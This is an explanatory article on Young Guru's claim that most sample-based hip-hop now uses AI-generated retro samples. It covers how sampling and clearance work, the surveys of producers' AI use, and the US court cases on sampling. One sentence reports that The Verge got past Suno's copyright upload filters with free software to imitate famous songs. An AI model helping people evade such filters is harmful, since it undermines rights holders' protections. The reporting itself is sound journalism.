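# Young Guru's claim that most sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-generated retro samples

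## How sampling and clearance work, and what a generated sample is

In March 2026 Rolling Stone published an estimate by Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime sound engineer, that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-generated imitations of old soul and funk records. The figure is one insider's judgement, not a measurement. The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"* reports it as an estimate, and the Rolling Stone passage in The Verge's running coverage of AI music describes it as Guru's guess.

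A sample is a piece of an existing recording reused in a new one. In sample-based hip-hop, one or more samples make up most of the instrumental, the music under the rapper's voice. Releasing such a track legally normally requires clearance, which is permission, usually paid for, from the owners of the old record. An AI system can now generate music that sounds like a 1971 soul single but was never played by a band, and a producer who builds on it has no obvious owner to ask. How much that changes depends on how producers use samples and what clearance costs them.

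### What a producer does with a sample

Hip-hop started with other people's records. At New York parties in the late 1970s, according to Complex, DJs such as Kool Herc and Grandmaster Flash repeated the "breaks" on funk, soul and disco records so that MCs could rap over them. A break is the stretch of a song where the singing stops and the rhythm section carries on. Nile Rodgers, who co-wrote Chic's "Good Times", went to a park jam in 1979 and watched MCs queue to rap while the DJ played only the break from that song.

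Funk and soul suited the purpose because the bands left drums and bass exposed for bars at a time, and because teenagers without instruments or music lessons could still get records. Machines such as the E-mu SP-1200 and the Akai MPC60 arrived in the late 1980s and let producers store a break and loop it without a DJ. James Brown, George Clinton and the Isley Brothers became staple sources. Public Enemy's "Fight the Power" contains 22 samples, according to WhoSampled, a website where users catalogue them.

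A producer starts by listening for a passage to sample. Parker Thiessen, an Edmonton musician, told Michael Rancic in *What Does Sampling Mean in An Era of Instant Music Generation* that he goes through thrift shops and dollar bins listening for a moment when a single instrument plays alone. Other producers search YouTube. The producer records the passage into a sampler or a computer program and cuts it into either one loop of a few bars or many short "chops" to play back in a new order. Slowing the audio down or speeding it up fits it to the new tempo. On older samplers this also lowers or raises the pitch, which is why the soul voices on many rap records sound squeaky. The producer then adds new drums, often a new bass line, and the rapper's vocals.

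How much of the original remains recognisable in a sample varies a lot. For the Notorious B.I.G.'s "Mo Money, Mo Problems", Puff Daddy and Stevie J isolated Rodgers's guitar from Diana Ross's "I'm Coming Out", had Kelly Price re-sing the introduction and added a new chorus. Anyone who knows the Ross record recognises it. By contrast, the DJ A-Trak told Complex that DJ Premier once made half a bar of a cheerful Bob James record sound angry. Sometimes a producer can't use a good passage because another instrument gets in the way. Todd Edwards, a dance producer known for tiny samples, told The Ringer about music he had to give up on because of a loud snare in the middle. He now uses an AI stem separator, which splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, bass and drums.

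### The two copyrights in a record

A commercial recording carries two copyrights, which people often confuse. *Music Licensing* (Contreras, 2022) reprints the US Copyright Office's explanation of the difference. The composition is the copyright in the melody, harmony and words. Songwriters own it together with their publishers, the companies that manage songs for them. The master is the copyright in one sound recording, usually owned by a record company. Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah" is a single composition, but more than 300 other artists have recorded it since 1984, and each recording has its own master.

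A sample copies part of a recording and the music in it, so the producer ordinarily needs permission for both. A replay, which is a new performance of the old song's music, needs no permission for the original recording. When Kanye West could not clear a Lauryn Hill recording for "All Falls Down", Syleena Johnson sang the part instead. The songwriters still have to agree to a replay. US law lets anyone record a cover version for a set royalty without asking, but the cover may not alter the song's "basic melody or fundamental character", and a rapper who puts new verses over a replayed hook has generally changed the song well beyond that limit.

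### Clearance, step by step

Record companies came to insist on clearance after a series of lawsuits in the early 1990s. The first step is to find who owns the recording and the composition. *How to Clear a Sample*, a guide by the entertainment lawyer Karl Fowlkes (2026), uses Toni Braxton's "He Wasn't Man Enough" as an example. Its label, LaFace, is defunct, so the request to use the master recording goes to the parent company, Sony Music. The composition takes longer because four people wrote the song. The public databases of ASCAP and BMI, two American societies that collect performance royalties for songwriters, list 28 per cent of it under ASCAP and 72 per cent under BMI. Several publishers control those shares, and all of them must approve the sample.

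That is a fairly easy case, with famous writers and large publishers. Chris Dampier, then head of publishing at the distributor TuneCore, told DJBooth (2020) that many shares are never registered, and that someone holding one or two per cent can turn up at the last minute with unreasonable demands. A sampled song can also contain older samples. Monaleo's "Beating Down Yo Block", a Houston rap single from the 2020s, reworks a Yungstar song that samples Kris Kross, who sampled the Notorious B.I.G., who had sampled Isaac Hayes's version of "Walk On By". Burt Bacharach, who co-wrote "Walk On By", is therefore one of the single's credited writers.

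The next step is to send the owners a request. They want to know how the track uses the sample, how much of it appears, whether the producer has altered or looped it, and how the artist will release the song, according to Symphonic's *What Is Sample Clearance* (2026). Replies can take weeks. Many artists use a clearance agent, who charges whether or not the owners agree. DMG Clearances' *Sample Services*, updated in March 2025, lists fees of $350 a side for research, requests and negotiation and another $500 a side for paperwork, with the master and composition counting as separate sides. For one sample, both stages on both sides cost $1,700, plus whatever the owners charge.

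An owner who is willing sends a quote. It normally includes a payment up front, often in the form of an advance. The songwriters and publishers also ask for a share of the new composition, and the owner of the old master for a royalty on the new one. Dampier gave typical figures in December 2020 and Fowlkes in April 2026:

| | December 2020 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront fee, master | up to $10,000 | $2,000–$10,000 |
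| Upfront fee, composition | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$10,000 |
| Royalty on the new master | 1.5–10% | 3–10% |
| Share of the new composition | 25–50% | up to 50% |

These figures are practitioners' rules of thumb. Fowlkes carried his over from an earlier version of his guide, so the table can't show how prices have changed. The fee he lists for the composition is the total for all its owners. Dampier's 50 per cent applies to a loop that plays under a rapper for the whole song. If the producer adds several other musical elements, the share might be only a third or a quarter.

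By Fowlkes's ranges, a single sample costs between $4,000 and $20,000 upfront. Dampier said that clearing the dozens of samples on Freddie Gibbs and Madlib's *Bandana* took over a year and an estimated $100,000 in upfront fees. In an extreme case, Steely Dan asked for $115,000 and all of the publishing royalties from "Deja Vu (Uptown Baby)" by Lord Tariq and Peter Gunz.

Artists get worse terms when they seek clearance after a record is released. The producer Ron Lawrence told Complex that David Bowie and Nile Rodgers took 100 per cent of the publishing on "Been Around the World", which samples Bowie's "Let's Dance", because the record had come out without clearance. The next time Lawrence sampled Rodgers, he asked first, and Rodgers took the usual 50 per cent.

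Owners can also refuse, and a single refusal or unanswered request stops the clearance. DMG's founder, Deborah Mannis-Gardner, told Okayplayer in *The "Queen of Music Clearance" Deborah Mannis-Gardner Talks About the Obstacles* that Prince turned down Kendrick Lamar and that Anita Baker does not allow sampling. She also described a two-year negotiation on behalf of Dr. Dre that collapsed when an owner who had agreed changed their mind before anyone had signed. In Audiomack's *The Importance of Clearing Samples* (2021), she put refusals at nine or ten per cent, the most her firm had ever seen, and said the difficulty was usually with the writers and artists, whose consent the labels and publishers seek. Cost stops many smaller acts much earlier. She said about 90 per cent of them reply to the estimate by saying they cannot pay.

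The price of clearance shaped the music. Thes One, of the Los Angeles group People Under the Stairs, described to The Ringer a "class system" in which stars could clear a famous record and everyone else had to do without samples or take the legal risk. *Creative License*, by McLeod and DiCola, draws on interviews with more than 100 musicians, lawyers, managers and others about the licensing system, and concludes that the system is inefficient and limits creativity. Producers had good reason to want old-sounding music with no owners well before AI could generate it.

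### Making a generated sample

A music generator is an AI system that produces finished audio from a text prompt or an uploaded recording. Suno and Udio are the best known. A generated sample is audio from such a system, made to sound like an old record and used as a producer would use a sample.

Producers who work this way mostly keep quiet about it, and the clearest public examples come from other genres. They start by writing a prompt. *No Instruments, No Problem* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab Times, describes staff at Suno's office in January 2026 typing phrases like "Afrobeat, flute, 90 BPM" and getting a rhythm at once. A prompt for a soul sample would name an era, instruments, a tempo and a style of singing, such as "1972 soul ballad, electric piano, strings, 78 BPM, pleading falsetto". The producer of the dance track "I Run" gave Suno a simpler prompt, "soulful vocal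 samples", as Ethan Beck reports in *The music industry is getting used to AI*.

Then the producer generates many versions. The Verge followed a group of Nashville songwriters who had two fully arranged demos thirty seconds after submitting a prompt. Suno's Pro plan allows up to 500 songs a month, so a producer loses little by throwing away nearly everything. But more attempts do not always bring more variety. Rancic found users of both Suno and Udio complaining on forums that they kept getting almost the same song.

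From here on, the process is ordinary sampling. A stem separator isolates the voice or the electric piano, and the producer picks the best few bars, shifts their pitch and speed, loops them and adds drums. The producer no longer has to search for old records or wait for a clearance quote, but still cuts and arranges the sample, and a listener may hear no difference in how the beat is put together.

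It matters a good deal whether the producer typed a description or uploaded a record. A producer who only types a description supplies no particular song, so any likeness to one comes from the system's training. With an upload, the system can follow the recording's melody and chords and render them in new sounds, which makes the result much closer to a replay of a composition that somebody owns. Suno's policy forbids uploading other people's copyrighted songs, and the service is supposed to recognise and block them. The Verge got past its filters with free software and little effort, and produced close imitations of Beyoncé's "Freedom" and Black Sabbath's "Paranoid".

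A generator learns from recordings, so even a sample made from a text prompt draws indirectly on old records. In a common design, software first compresses each recording in a large collection into a long series of numbers. The model predicts missing or upcoming numbers from the rest of the series and a written description of the music. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the settings capture patterns such as which chords tend to follow which, or how a snare drum rings on a 1960s tape. Given a prompt, the trained model produces a new series of numbers, which the software turns back into sound.

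Generating a sample is different from pasting together parts of stored recordings. In an August 2025 court filing, quoted in Sportskeeda's *We in a lazy day and age*, Suno argued that its tools "exclusively generate new sounds, rather than stitching together samples". The tools were still trained on existing recordings, which Suno has described as "essentially all music files on the Internet". Rancic takes that phrase as a sign that the training material probably included unlicensed music.

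The Ringer asked Mannis-Gardner about a beat that seems to sample Earth, Wind & Fire, although the band never recorded the song. She replied that the producer would need a licence for every Earth, Wind & Fire song the AI had used to imitate the group, and another for the generated song. Her firm earns its money from clearance fees, so she has a financial interest in this view. She also called for new regulation specific to AI in music, which suggests that she did not expect the existing licensing rules to be enough. A producer who wanted to follow her advice would get stuck at the first step, because no label or publishing database has an entry for a song that never existed, and prompting the AI produces no list of the records that shaped the result.

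## What Young Guru said and what supports the figure

Rolling Stone's article was about professionals across the music business who use music generators without admitting it. This account of it relies on The Decoder's summary and a short passage that The Verge quotes. In that passage, Rolling Stone reports that hip-hop producers now commonly make funk and soul samples with AI "rather than license original music or hire musicians". The passage then gives Guru's guess that producers now make "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop "this way".

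Only the words "more than half" are Young Guru's, and the reporter wrote the description of the method. Neither outlet explains how he reached the figure or which producers and period he meant.

"This way" refers to the sentence about funk and soul samples, so the claim is about the sample, not the rest of the track. A subheading in The Decoder applies it to whole tracks: "More than half of sample-based hip-hop tracks are reportedly AI-generated". If a rapper writes and records three verses over a generated four-bar loop, the track fits Guru's claim, but few people would call the track itself AI-generated.

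The summary at the top of The Decoder's article comes closer, with "AI-generated retro samples rather than licensed original recordings", but it implies that each generated sample replaced a licensed one. Deborah Mannis-Gardner says most small acts can't afford clearance. Without a generator, many of them would have used an uncleared record or a royalty-free loop, or dropped the idea. So even if Guru is right about the share of tracks, the owners of old records might have lost much less than half of their clearance income.

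Machine Brief's retelling, *Music Industry's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" AI Policy Hides Widespread Adoption*, dates the shift to "the past two years", a detail missing from both The Decoder's summary and the passage The Verge quotes.

### Young Guru's experience and his views on AI

Young Guru (Gimel Keaton) had been Jay-Z's engineer for about 25 years by 2023, according to Okayplayer's *Young Guru, Hip-Hop's Tech-Forward Innovator, Shares His Concerns with AI*. He engineered the album *4:44*, has spoken at New York University and MIT, and has taught at Long Island University's Roc Nation School. According to HotNewHipHop, he responded to listeners' complaints about young producers reworking hits from the 2000s by saying that he had sampled 1970s songs himself in the mid-1990s.

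As an engineer, Guru records vocals and mixes songs, so he hears music by established artists before its release and hears what people say in the studio. He is well placed to notice that a practice has become common. He sees much less of the beats that amateurs make at home, which far outnumber the sessions any engineer could attend. An AI-generated electric piano part also reaches him as an ordinary audio file, so unless the producer tells him where it came from, he has to judge by ear.

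Young Guru had warned about AI for three years before Rolling Stone spoke to him. In early 2023 a fake Kendrick Lamar vocal left him "scared", Bras Nevares reported in *Young Guru Is "Scared" About A.I. Technology Following Fake Kendrick Lamar Track*. On 31 March 2023 he posted an AI-generated Jay-Z verse on Instagram and wrote that "you can't stop technology" but "we have to protect the rights of the artist", according to Hypefresh. Soon afterwards the producer Timbaland announced a program that would let people rap in the voices of dead stars. Guru called it "dangerous" and "corny" and put himself "on the side of the Luddites", the English textile workers who smashed machines early in the industrial revolution.

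His interview with Okayplayer that year was more measured. He said he was not against technology and that experts could use AI to supplement their skill, but he worried that beginners would use it as a substitute, like first-graders given calculators before they could add. He wanted a legal way to pay people for the use of their voices, as the law had eventually provided for samples. He also expected somebody to make records by typing instructions such as "Give me a bassline like this", and thought that person could matter as much to the culture as he had, because listeners don't care how a song is made. He admitted that he had not yet "sat down and listened to a bunch of it".

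In June 2025 Timbaland's company Stage Zero announced TaTa, an AI "artist" whose music would come from Suno. Guru replied on Instagram, "Human expression can never be reduced to this!!!" Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) quotes that line, and Complex's *Young Guru Calls Out Timbaland Over AI Project* quotes more of the reply, including "Do you not realize what is going on in the world".

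Guru's being a critic adds little support to his estimate. Courts treat statements that damage the speaker's own interests as more reliable because people rarely invent things that hurt them, but this estimate doesn't hurt Guru. He dislikes the trend, but he loses nothing if people believe that generated samples are everywhere, and a high number makes his warning more urgent. He had also predicted this kind of music-making in 2023, and people readily notice examples that prove them right. His record does rule out one motive, since he isn't promoting a music generator. He has probably seen generated samples become common among people he works with, but that gives little reason to prefer "more than half" to, say, a quarter.

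### Beats, songs and streams

Even complete data would not settle whether Guru is right, because "more than half of sample-based hip-hop" could refer to beats made, songs released, streams or some other total. Suppose producers make 1,000 sample-based beats in a month, 600 with generated samples and 400 with samples from old records. Artists release songs on 100 of these beats. Only 40 of those songs use generated samples, because such samples take little effort and producers make many beats with them that nobody wants. Those 40 songs average 50,000 streams each, while the other 60, which include more work by well-known artists, average 300,000. Generated samples would then be in 60% of the beats and 40% of the songs, and those songs would get 10% of the streams.

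| Invented example | Generated samples | Old records | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats made | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Songs released | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Streams | 2 million | 18 million | 10% |

"More than half" is true of the beats but not of the songs or the streams. The share of streams can also change without any change in producers' habits. If one of the 40 songs became a hit with 30 million streams, the generated share would rise from 10 to about 64 per cent.

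The streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated songs a day, about 44 per cent of all uploads, but that they made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, according to The Verge. Deezer removes such songs from its recommendations, which must account for some of the difference. It later put the share of uploads at half, and said bots were behind 85 per cent of the streams of AI music. If that was also true of the earlier figures, people listening to AI songs would account for less than half a per cent of all streams. Deezer counts only songs generated entirely by AI, so its figures don't measure how many rappers use generated samples.

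The category "sample-based" is loose too. Anyone counting would have to decide whether a trap song with two seconds of a sampled voice is sample-based, and whether a track with a generated string line over a drum break from a real funk record counts as made "this way". If only songs built around a soul or funk loop count, the total is small, and a modest number of songs with generated samples could make up half of it.

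### The Sonarworks survey

The Decoder's article also cites a survey of more than 1,100 producers, engineers and songwriters, in which seven in ten said they at least experimented with AI tools and one in five said they used them regularly. Sonarworks, which makes software that corrects the sound of speakers and headphones, commissioned the survey from the recording magazine Sound On Sound. Sonarworks also sells an AI virtual vocalist called VoiceAI, as Inglis (2026) notes in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

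Sound On Sound recruited respondents for its *Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey* through an open call to producers, engineers, sound designers and "creators worldwide". The invitation said the questions would take five to eight minutes and offered a prize draw for those who finished. 1,194 people responded. According to Sonarworks, 43 per cent were producers, 21 per cent audio engineers and 14 per cent songwriters, and the rest included sound designers and educators. Inglis argues that the results are representative because over 70 per cent of the respondents are working professionals with more than a decade's experience. But that experience doesn't show that they resemble the professionals who ignored the invitation, who may well have weaker opinions about AI, for or against.

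The "seven in ten" figure combines two groups. Owsinski reports in *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech* that about 21 per cent called themselves regular users and almost 49 per cent said they were still experimenting. The experimenting group could include people who tried a tool once and disliked it.

Most of the use was technical. Audio restoration, which removes hiss, clicks and other noise, was the most common at 58 per cent, followed by mixing assistants at 38 per cent and mastering services, which prepare a finished mix for release, at 34 per cent. Respondents also named stem separation as useful. Only 21 per cent, or about 250 people, used AI composition tools. That group could include both producers who generate soul samples and songwriters who ask a program to suggest the next chord.

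Sonarworks does not report asking about generated samples, and its respondents mostly worked in other kinds of music. When asked to name up to three main genres, 45 per cent named rock and pop, 38 per cent named electronic music, 24 per cent named ambient music, and 24 per cent named film or game scores. Inglis gives no figure for hip-hop. Respondents thought hip-hop was less exposed to AI than dance music or mainstream pop because a rap song depends on the person performing it. A generated sample replaces the band on the old record but not the rapper, so their reasoning doesn't apply to Guru's claim.

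Sonarworks also counted people, while Guru was talking about music. Suppose a fifth of sample-based producers used generated samples in everything they made and the rest never did. That fifth would still produce more than half of the beats if they averaged over four times as many as the others. A generator saves the hours a producer would spend looking for records, so some difference in output is plausible, but a fourfold one is a lot to assume. The survey is therefore consistent with Guru being either right or far off.

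### Surveys that come closer

Tracklib, a Swedish company that sells access to old songs already cleared for sampling, came closest to asking producers about this directly. Its *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025) reports on an online survey of 1,734 producers in October 2025. Of these, 32 per cent used AI in their productions, up from 25 per cent in the company's earlier survey, which Music Business Worldwide covered in *25% of music producers are now using AI, survey says*. Among those who used AI, three-quarters used it for separating stems, 54 per cent for mastering and equalisation, 31 per cent for "generating elements" and 6 per cent for generating full songs.

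A generated sample would most naturally count as an element, but so would a generated drum hit or melody. Thirty-one per cent of 32 per cent is about 10 per cent of all respondents. Some producers generate a whole song to cut a few bars from it and might have ticked the "full songs" box instead, but that would add at most 2 percentage points. Tracklib's (2025) press release for the survey says that 6 per cent "of producers" use fully generative tools, but the report's chart gives 6 per cent of those who already use AI.

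If one producer in ten used generated samples, each would have to make more than nine times as many beats as each of the others for Guru's figure to hold, which is hard to believe. If his claim is about the number of beats, Tracklib's survey is the best numerical evidence against it. But Tracklib recruited respondents from its own social media following, which probably has unusually many people who like sampling real records. The company sells those records and benefits from the idea that producers are rejecting AI. It surveyed producers of every genre and did not report hip-hop separately. Generators also improved between October 2025 and March 2026, and more producers may have started using them.

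Like Tracklib's survey, one restricted to hip-hop gives some evidence against Young Guru's claim. Rap Fame, an app for recording and sharing rap, questioned about 1,500 of its users in early spring 2026, around the time of the Rolling Stone article. In Rap Fame's *The Rap Report* (2026), 75 per cent said they used no AI to make tracks, 19 per cent sometimes did, 2 per cent regularly did and about 5 per cent weren't sure. But many users rap over beats that somebody else made, so they may truthfully report using no AI without knowing where a soul loop in the beat came from. Also, under 9 per cent of users make boom bap, the drum-heavy 1990s style most closely tied to chopped samples, while a quarter make trap and a fifth make drill.

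Some surveys produce much higher numbers. LANDR, which sells AI mastering and other music tools, questioned 1,200 music makers from its own community in autumn 2025, and Hypebot (2025) reported that 87 per cent of them used AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Use AI at all | Closest figure to generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR, via Hypebot, autumn 2025 | 1,200 LANDR users | 87% | none reported here |
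| Tracklib, October 2025 | 1,734 Tracklib followers | 32% | about 10% generate "elements" |
| Sonarworks, published February 2026 | 1,194 people who answered an open call | about 70% | 21% use composition tools |
| Rap Fame, spring 2026 | about 1,500 app users | about 21% | none |

Reported AI use is highest among users of a company that sells AI tools and far lower among followers of a company that sells old records. What counts as "using AI" also varies. In an older survey of 1,600 self-releasing artists by the distributor TuneCore and its parent company Believe, also reported by Music Business Worldwide, 27 per cent had used AI, and more than half of those had used it to make artwork. A useful survey would ask sample-based producers how many of their last ten released beats contained a generated sample, and would recruit them from song credits instead of a company's customers.

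### Secrecy and the honor system

All these surveys depend on honest answers, and Rolling Stone's article is mainly about secrecy. According to The Decoder, producers and songwriters follow a "don't ask, don't tell" rule because they fear a backlash like the one the singer Teddy Swims faced when he admitted using AI. The songwriter Michelle Lewis said that colleagues privately find it "kind of awesome" to get a full arrangement without paying a producer or sharing the copyright. Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne, said she sent a demo made with AI to a "big star", who wanted to record the song. The producer David Baron is convinced that AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts. These accounts make hidden use in professional studios credible, but they are mostly about demos and pop songs. In The Decoder's summary, Guru is the only person who discusses hip-hop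 samples.

Record companies have no software that reliably detects AI music, according to the same summary, so they rely on an "honor system" and take the word of the people who deliver the song. Streaming services label AI music in much the same way. The Verge reported that Apple Music asks record companies to tag songs in which AI generated "a material portion" of the recording, and assumes that an untagged song contains none. An AI-generated soul sample looped under a whole rap song would seem to qualify, but the tag is voluntary and the producer may never have told the record company that the sample came from AI.

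A study reported in Kielty's *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (2026) gives some evidence of how well self-reporting works. Submitters had labelled about a third of the AI tracks as human-made. The 40 per cent in the headline covers songs that were "AI-generated or AI-assisted", so some of the human-made labels may have been sincere. An artist who used AI only to tidy up a vocal could reasonably call the song human-made.

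Surveys differ on how many musicians would hide their use of AI. Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results* reports that over half of the 1,141 musicians in an older survey by the studio company Pirate would conceal it. In the Sonarworks survey, only 6 per cent said they would prefer to hide it, but many favoured what Inglis calls "situational disclosure", which means admitting to AI use if someone asks. The two results are closer than they look, because musicians who disclose only when asked will say nothing if nobody asks.

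Several people who describe this silence have something to sell. Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, told The Guardian that people had called his product "the Ozempic of the music industry" and had said that "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". Suno raised $250 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion. The belief that every professional already uses Suno helps to justify that valuation and makes musicians who don't use it feel that they are falling behind. Sonarworks had also promoted the idea of hidden use before. In April 2025, Bova's interview with its chief executive, *'You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It'*, ran under a headline saying that "tons" of producers were secretly using AI.

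Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has gone further than either. He said of the producers, songwriters and studios he works with in pop, R&B and some hip-hop that "every single one of them is using AI". The Los Angeles musician Ari Herstand called this "patently false". In *AI Music Is An Abomination*, Herstand says Grammy winners in his own circle don't use it, and asks why, if everyone does, no songwriter, artist or producer outside Suno's payroll talks about it with pride. They may disagree partly over what counts as using AI, since Mason could be including producers who only use it to separate stems.

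Herstand answers his own question by writing that if the claim of universal use is true, the users must be ashamed. This weakens his case, because ashamed users would keep quiet, as would people with nothing to admit, so the lack of confessions can't distinguish between them. Some well-known hip-hop artists have also spoken publicly about AI since Guru made his estimate. In August 2026, *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music* (Johri and Rivera, 2026) listed Dr. Dre, Tyga and Bryson Tiller among those who embrace AI as a tool, and Tyler, the Creator, SZA and Doja Cat among its opponents. Dre compared AI music to synthesisers and said "I'm embracing it", according to TechRadar's *'Some people are afraid of learning new things'*. Herstand had used Dre sampling a Parliament record as his example of the real craft. Dre's remark makes it harder to argue that no respected producer will defend AI in public,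 but it doesn't show whether any of his records contains a generated sample.

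## The court cases that made clearance necessary, and why imitation escapes part of it

A generated sample saves a producer money only if the law treats it differently from a sample of an old record. The American rules on sampling old records come largely from three lawsuits.

### Biz Markie and Gilbert O'Sullivan

Throughout the 1980s, rappers and record companies settled their disputes over samples out of court. They did so because both sides feared a sweeping decision, according to *All Samples Cleared!* (McLeish, 2020), a musicology thesis on the case that finally produced one.

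In 1991 the rapper Biz Markie released "Alone Again", which uses four bars of Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 piano ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)". Markie also sang the refrain. Markie's lawyers had sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother, who was his agent, to ask for consent. O'Sullivan would not license the song, and Markie's label, Cold Chillin', released the album without permission.

In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991), Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York began his ruling with "Thou shalt not steal". He treated only the ownership of the song and the recording as an open question. He did not consider whether four bars were too little to matter, or whether fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, applied. He counted a letter from the defendants' lawyers against them, reasoning that nobody offers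 to pay for material without a valid copyright. The defendants argued that others in rap did the same thing, which Duffy called "totally specious". He granted an injunction against the defendants and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one had critics. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, called it a harsh rule in "an opinion devoid of reasoning or precedent". The ruling still changed the business. McLeish writes that the music industry adopted strict licensing procedures because fighting a lawsuit could cost far more than paying for a sample in advance.

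Many accounts also blame the ruling for ending hip-hop's densest sample collages. McLeish, who studied more than 300 songs from 1988 to 1993, describes the period as one of "creative resilience rather than catastrophe". She found that the average number of samples per song changed, but unevenly across styles.

### Two seconds of guitar and a quarter-second of horns

Duffy's ruling left open whether a sample could be so small that it needed no permission. Two federal appeals courts have since given opposite answers.

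The first case, *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films*, concerned N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'". The song samples two seconds of guitar from the opening of Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", in which the three notes of a chord are played in very quick succession. The producer lowered the pitch and looped the passage, which appears five times for about seven seconds each. A 1998 film, *I Got the Hook Up*, used the N.W.A song, and Westbound Records, which claimed to own the Funkadelic master recording, sued the film company. The trial judge listened to both songs and ruled for the film company because he decided that no reasonable juror would recognise the source, even one who knew the music of Funkadelic's leader, George Clinton.

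In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, reversed him. Judge Ralph Guy wrote, "Get a license or do not sample," in an opinion that Charles Cronin reprints with a critical commentary. Guy relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, but he also argued on practical grounds that the rule is easy to enforce and that nobody samples by accident. He expected licence prices to stay reasonable because the owner of a recording cannot charge more than it would cost to re-create the passage in a studio.

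That last reason depends on the cost of imitation, which music generators have lowered. In 2005, re-creating a soul passage meant paying for players and studio time, but a generator can now produce something similar for part of a monthly subscription. By Guy's logic, a producer who only wants an old-sounding loop should now pay the owner of a master almost nothing. An owner could still charge a producer who wants listeners to recognise a particular record. Guy's price limit applied only to the master, and he noted that anyone who imitates a recording still has to clear the composition.

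The second case was about Madonna's "Vogue" (1990). The company VMG Salsoul alleged that her producer, Shep Pettibone, had copied a 0.23-second horn chord from "Love Break", a record he had worked on in the early 1980s. It said he raised the chord by half a step, shortened it, added effects and put other instruments over it. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, assumed this was true and still ruled for Madonna. Under the long-standing "de minimis" rule, copying is too trivial to infringe if an average audience would not recognise it. Salsoul's own expert first said that Pettibone had copied two different horn hits, then decided after hearing the separate tracks that he had copied only one. The judges thought an ordinary listener would be no better at identifying what had been copied.

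The courts disagreed about one sentence in section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. That sentence gives the owner of a recording no claim over another recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". Fixation means capturing a sound in a recording. Guy inferred from the word "entirely" that if a record made wholly of new sounds is safe, a record containing any copied sound is not. Judge Susan Graber, writing for the Ninth Circuit, called this a logical fallacy, because protecting one kind of record doesn't imply that every other kind infringes.

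Graber was right about the logic, but the strict rule does not depend on Guy's inference. Judge Barry Silverman pointed out in dissent that another section gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce their recordings, with no stated exception for small amounts. Graber replied that courts had applied the de minimis rule across copyright law for well over a century, and that Congress would have said so if it wanted recordings treated differently. She also cited a 1976 House of Representatives report that describes infringement as reproducing "all or any substantial portion" of a recording's sounds.

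The conflict remains, so the same two-second sample can infringe in Nashville and be lawful in Los Angeles. Guy wrote that he would have agreed with the trial judge's result if he had used the trial judge's test. Because record companies release songs nationwide, careful ones clear even very short samples. The disagreement matters much less for a four-bar soul loop that plays under a whole rap song. Listeners can plainly hear the loop, so the producer needs permission under either rule unless a fair use defence succeeds. Guy left that defence open for the film company.

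### What skipping clearance can cost

Ye, formerly Kanye West, and Ty Dolla $ign released "Fuk Sumn" on their album *Vultures 1* in February 2024. Representatives of the Memphis rappers behind the 1994 track "Drink a Yak (Part 2)" sued, saying the song contained at least two vocal passages taken directly from that track. According to their account in Rolling Stone India's *Kanye West Ghosted 'Fuk Sumn' Sample Negotiations*, Ye's lawyers asked for clearance only after the album was out. They said Ye dismissed his whole legal and business team after months of negotiation, and the next lawyer to take up the talks did not stay long either. Meanwhile, the song passed 150 million streams on Spotify.

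*Kanye West Finally Settles "Vultures 1" Sample Dispute* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the two sides confirmed a settlement in principle on 18 March 2026. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot compare the settlement with what clearance would have cost in advance. But the owners, like David Bowie and Nile Rodgers with "Been Around the World", negotiated after release, which gave them an advantage because Ye could no longer easily swap the sample for a cheaper one.

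Owners can also force a song off the market. Donna Summer's estate denied permission to use her 1977 hit "I Feel Love" in another *Vultures 1* track, "Good (Don't Die)", and sued over its use. Streaming services removed the track, and it had not returned when Rolling Stone India reported that the estate had settled.

A rapper with a few thousand streams faces a smaller risk, since the owner may never hear the song and has little to gain from a lawsuit. If the song becomes a hit, the rapper has to negotiate from the same position as Ye.

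### The freedom to imitate a recording

Guy and Graber disagreed about tiny samples, but they agreed about imitation. Guy wrote that anyone is "free to imitate or simulate" a recording without copying the recording itself. Graber said that a band could make its own version of "Love Break" and sound very similar without infringing the master. Replays depend on this freedom, which the 1976 House report extends to a performer who sets out to copy another's performance "as exactly as possible".

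The Seventh Circuit's *Eddie Richardson v. Karim Kharbouch* (2025) shows how far that freedom goes. In 2012 Richardson, then sixteen, posted a hip-hop beat online. Months later he heard what he believed was his beat in "Ain't Worried About Nothin", a hit by Karim Kharbouch, who performs as French Montana. The judges agreed that the two beats sounded "indistinguishable", but Richardson lost because he had registered a copyright only in the recording, not in the composition, and so had to show that someone had copied his actual audio. He never questioned the song's producer under oath, and his expert called the tracks "shockingly similar" without saying that one sampled the other. The judges did not take a side on tiny samples, because Richardson had not shown that there was a sample.

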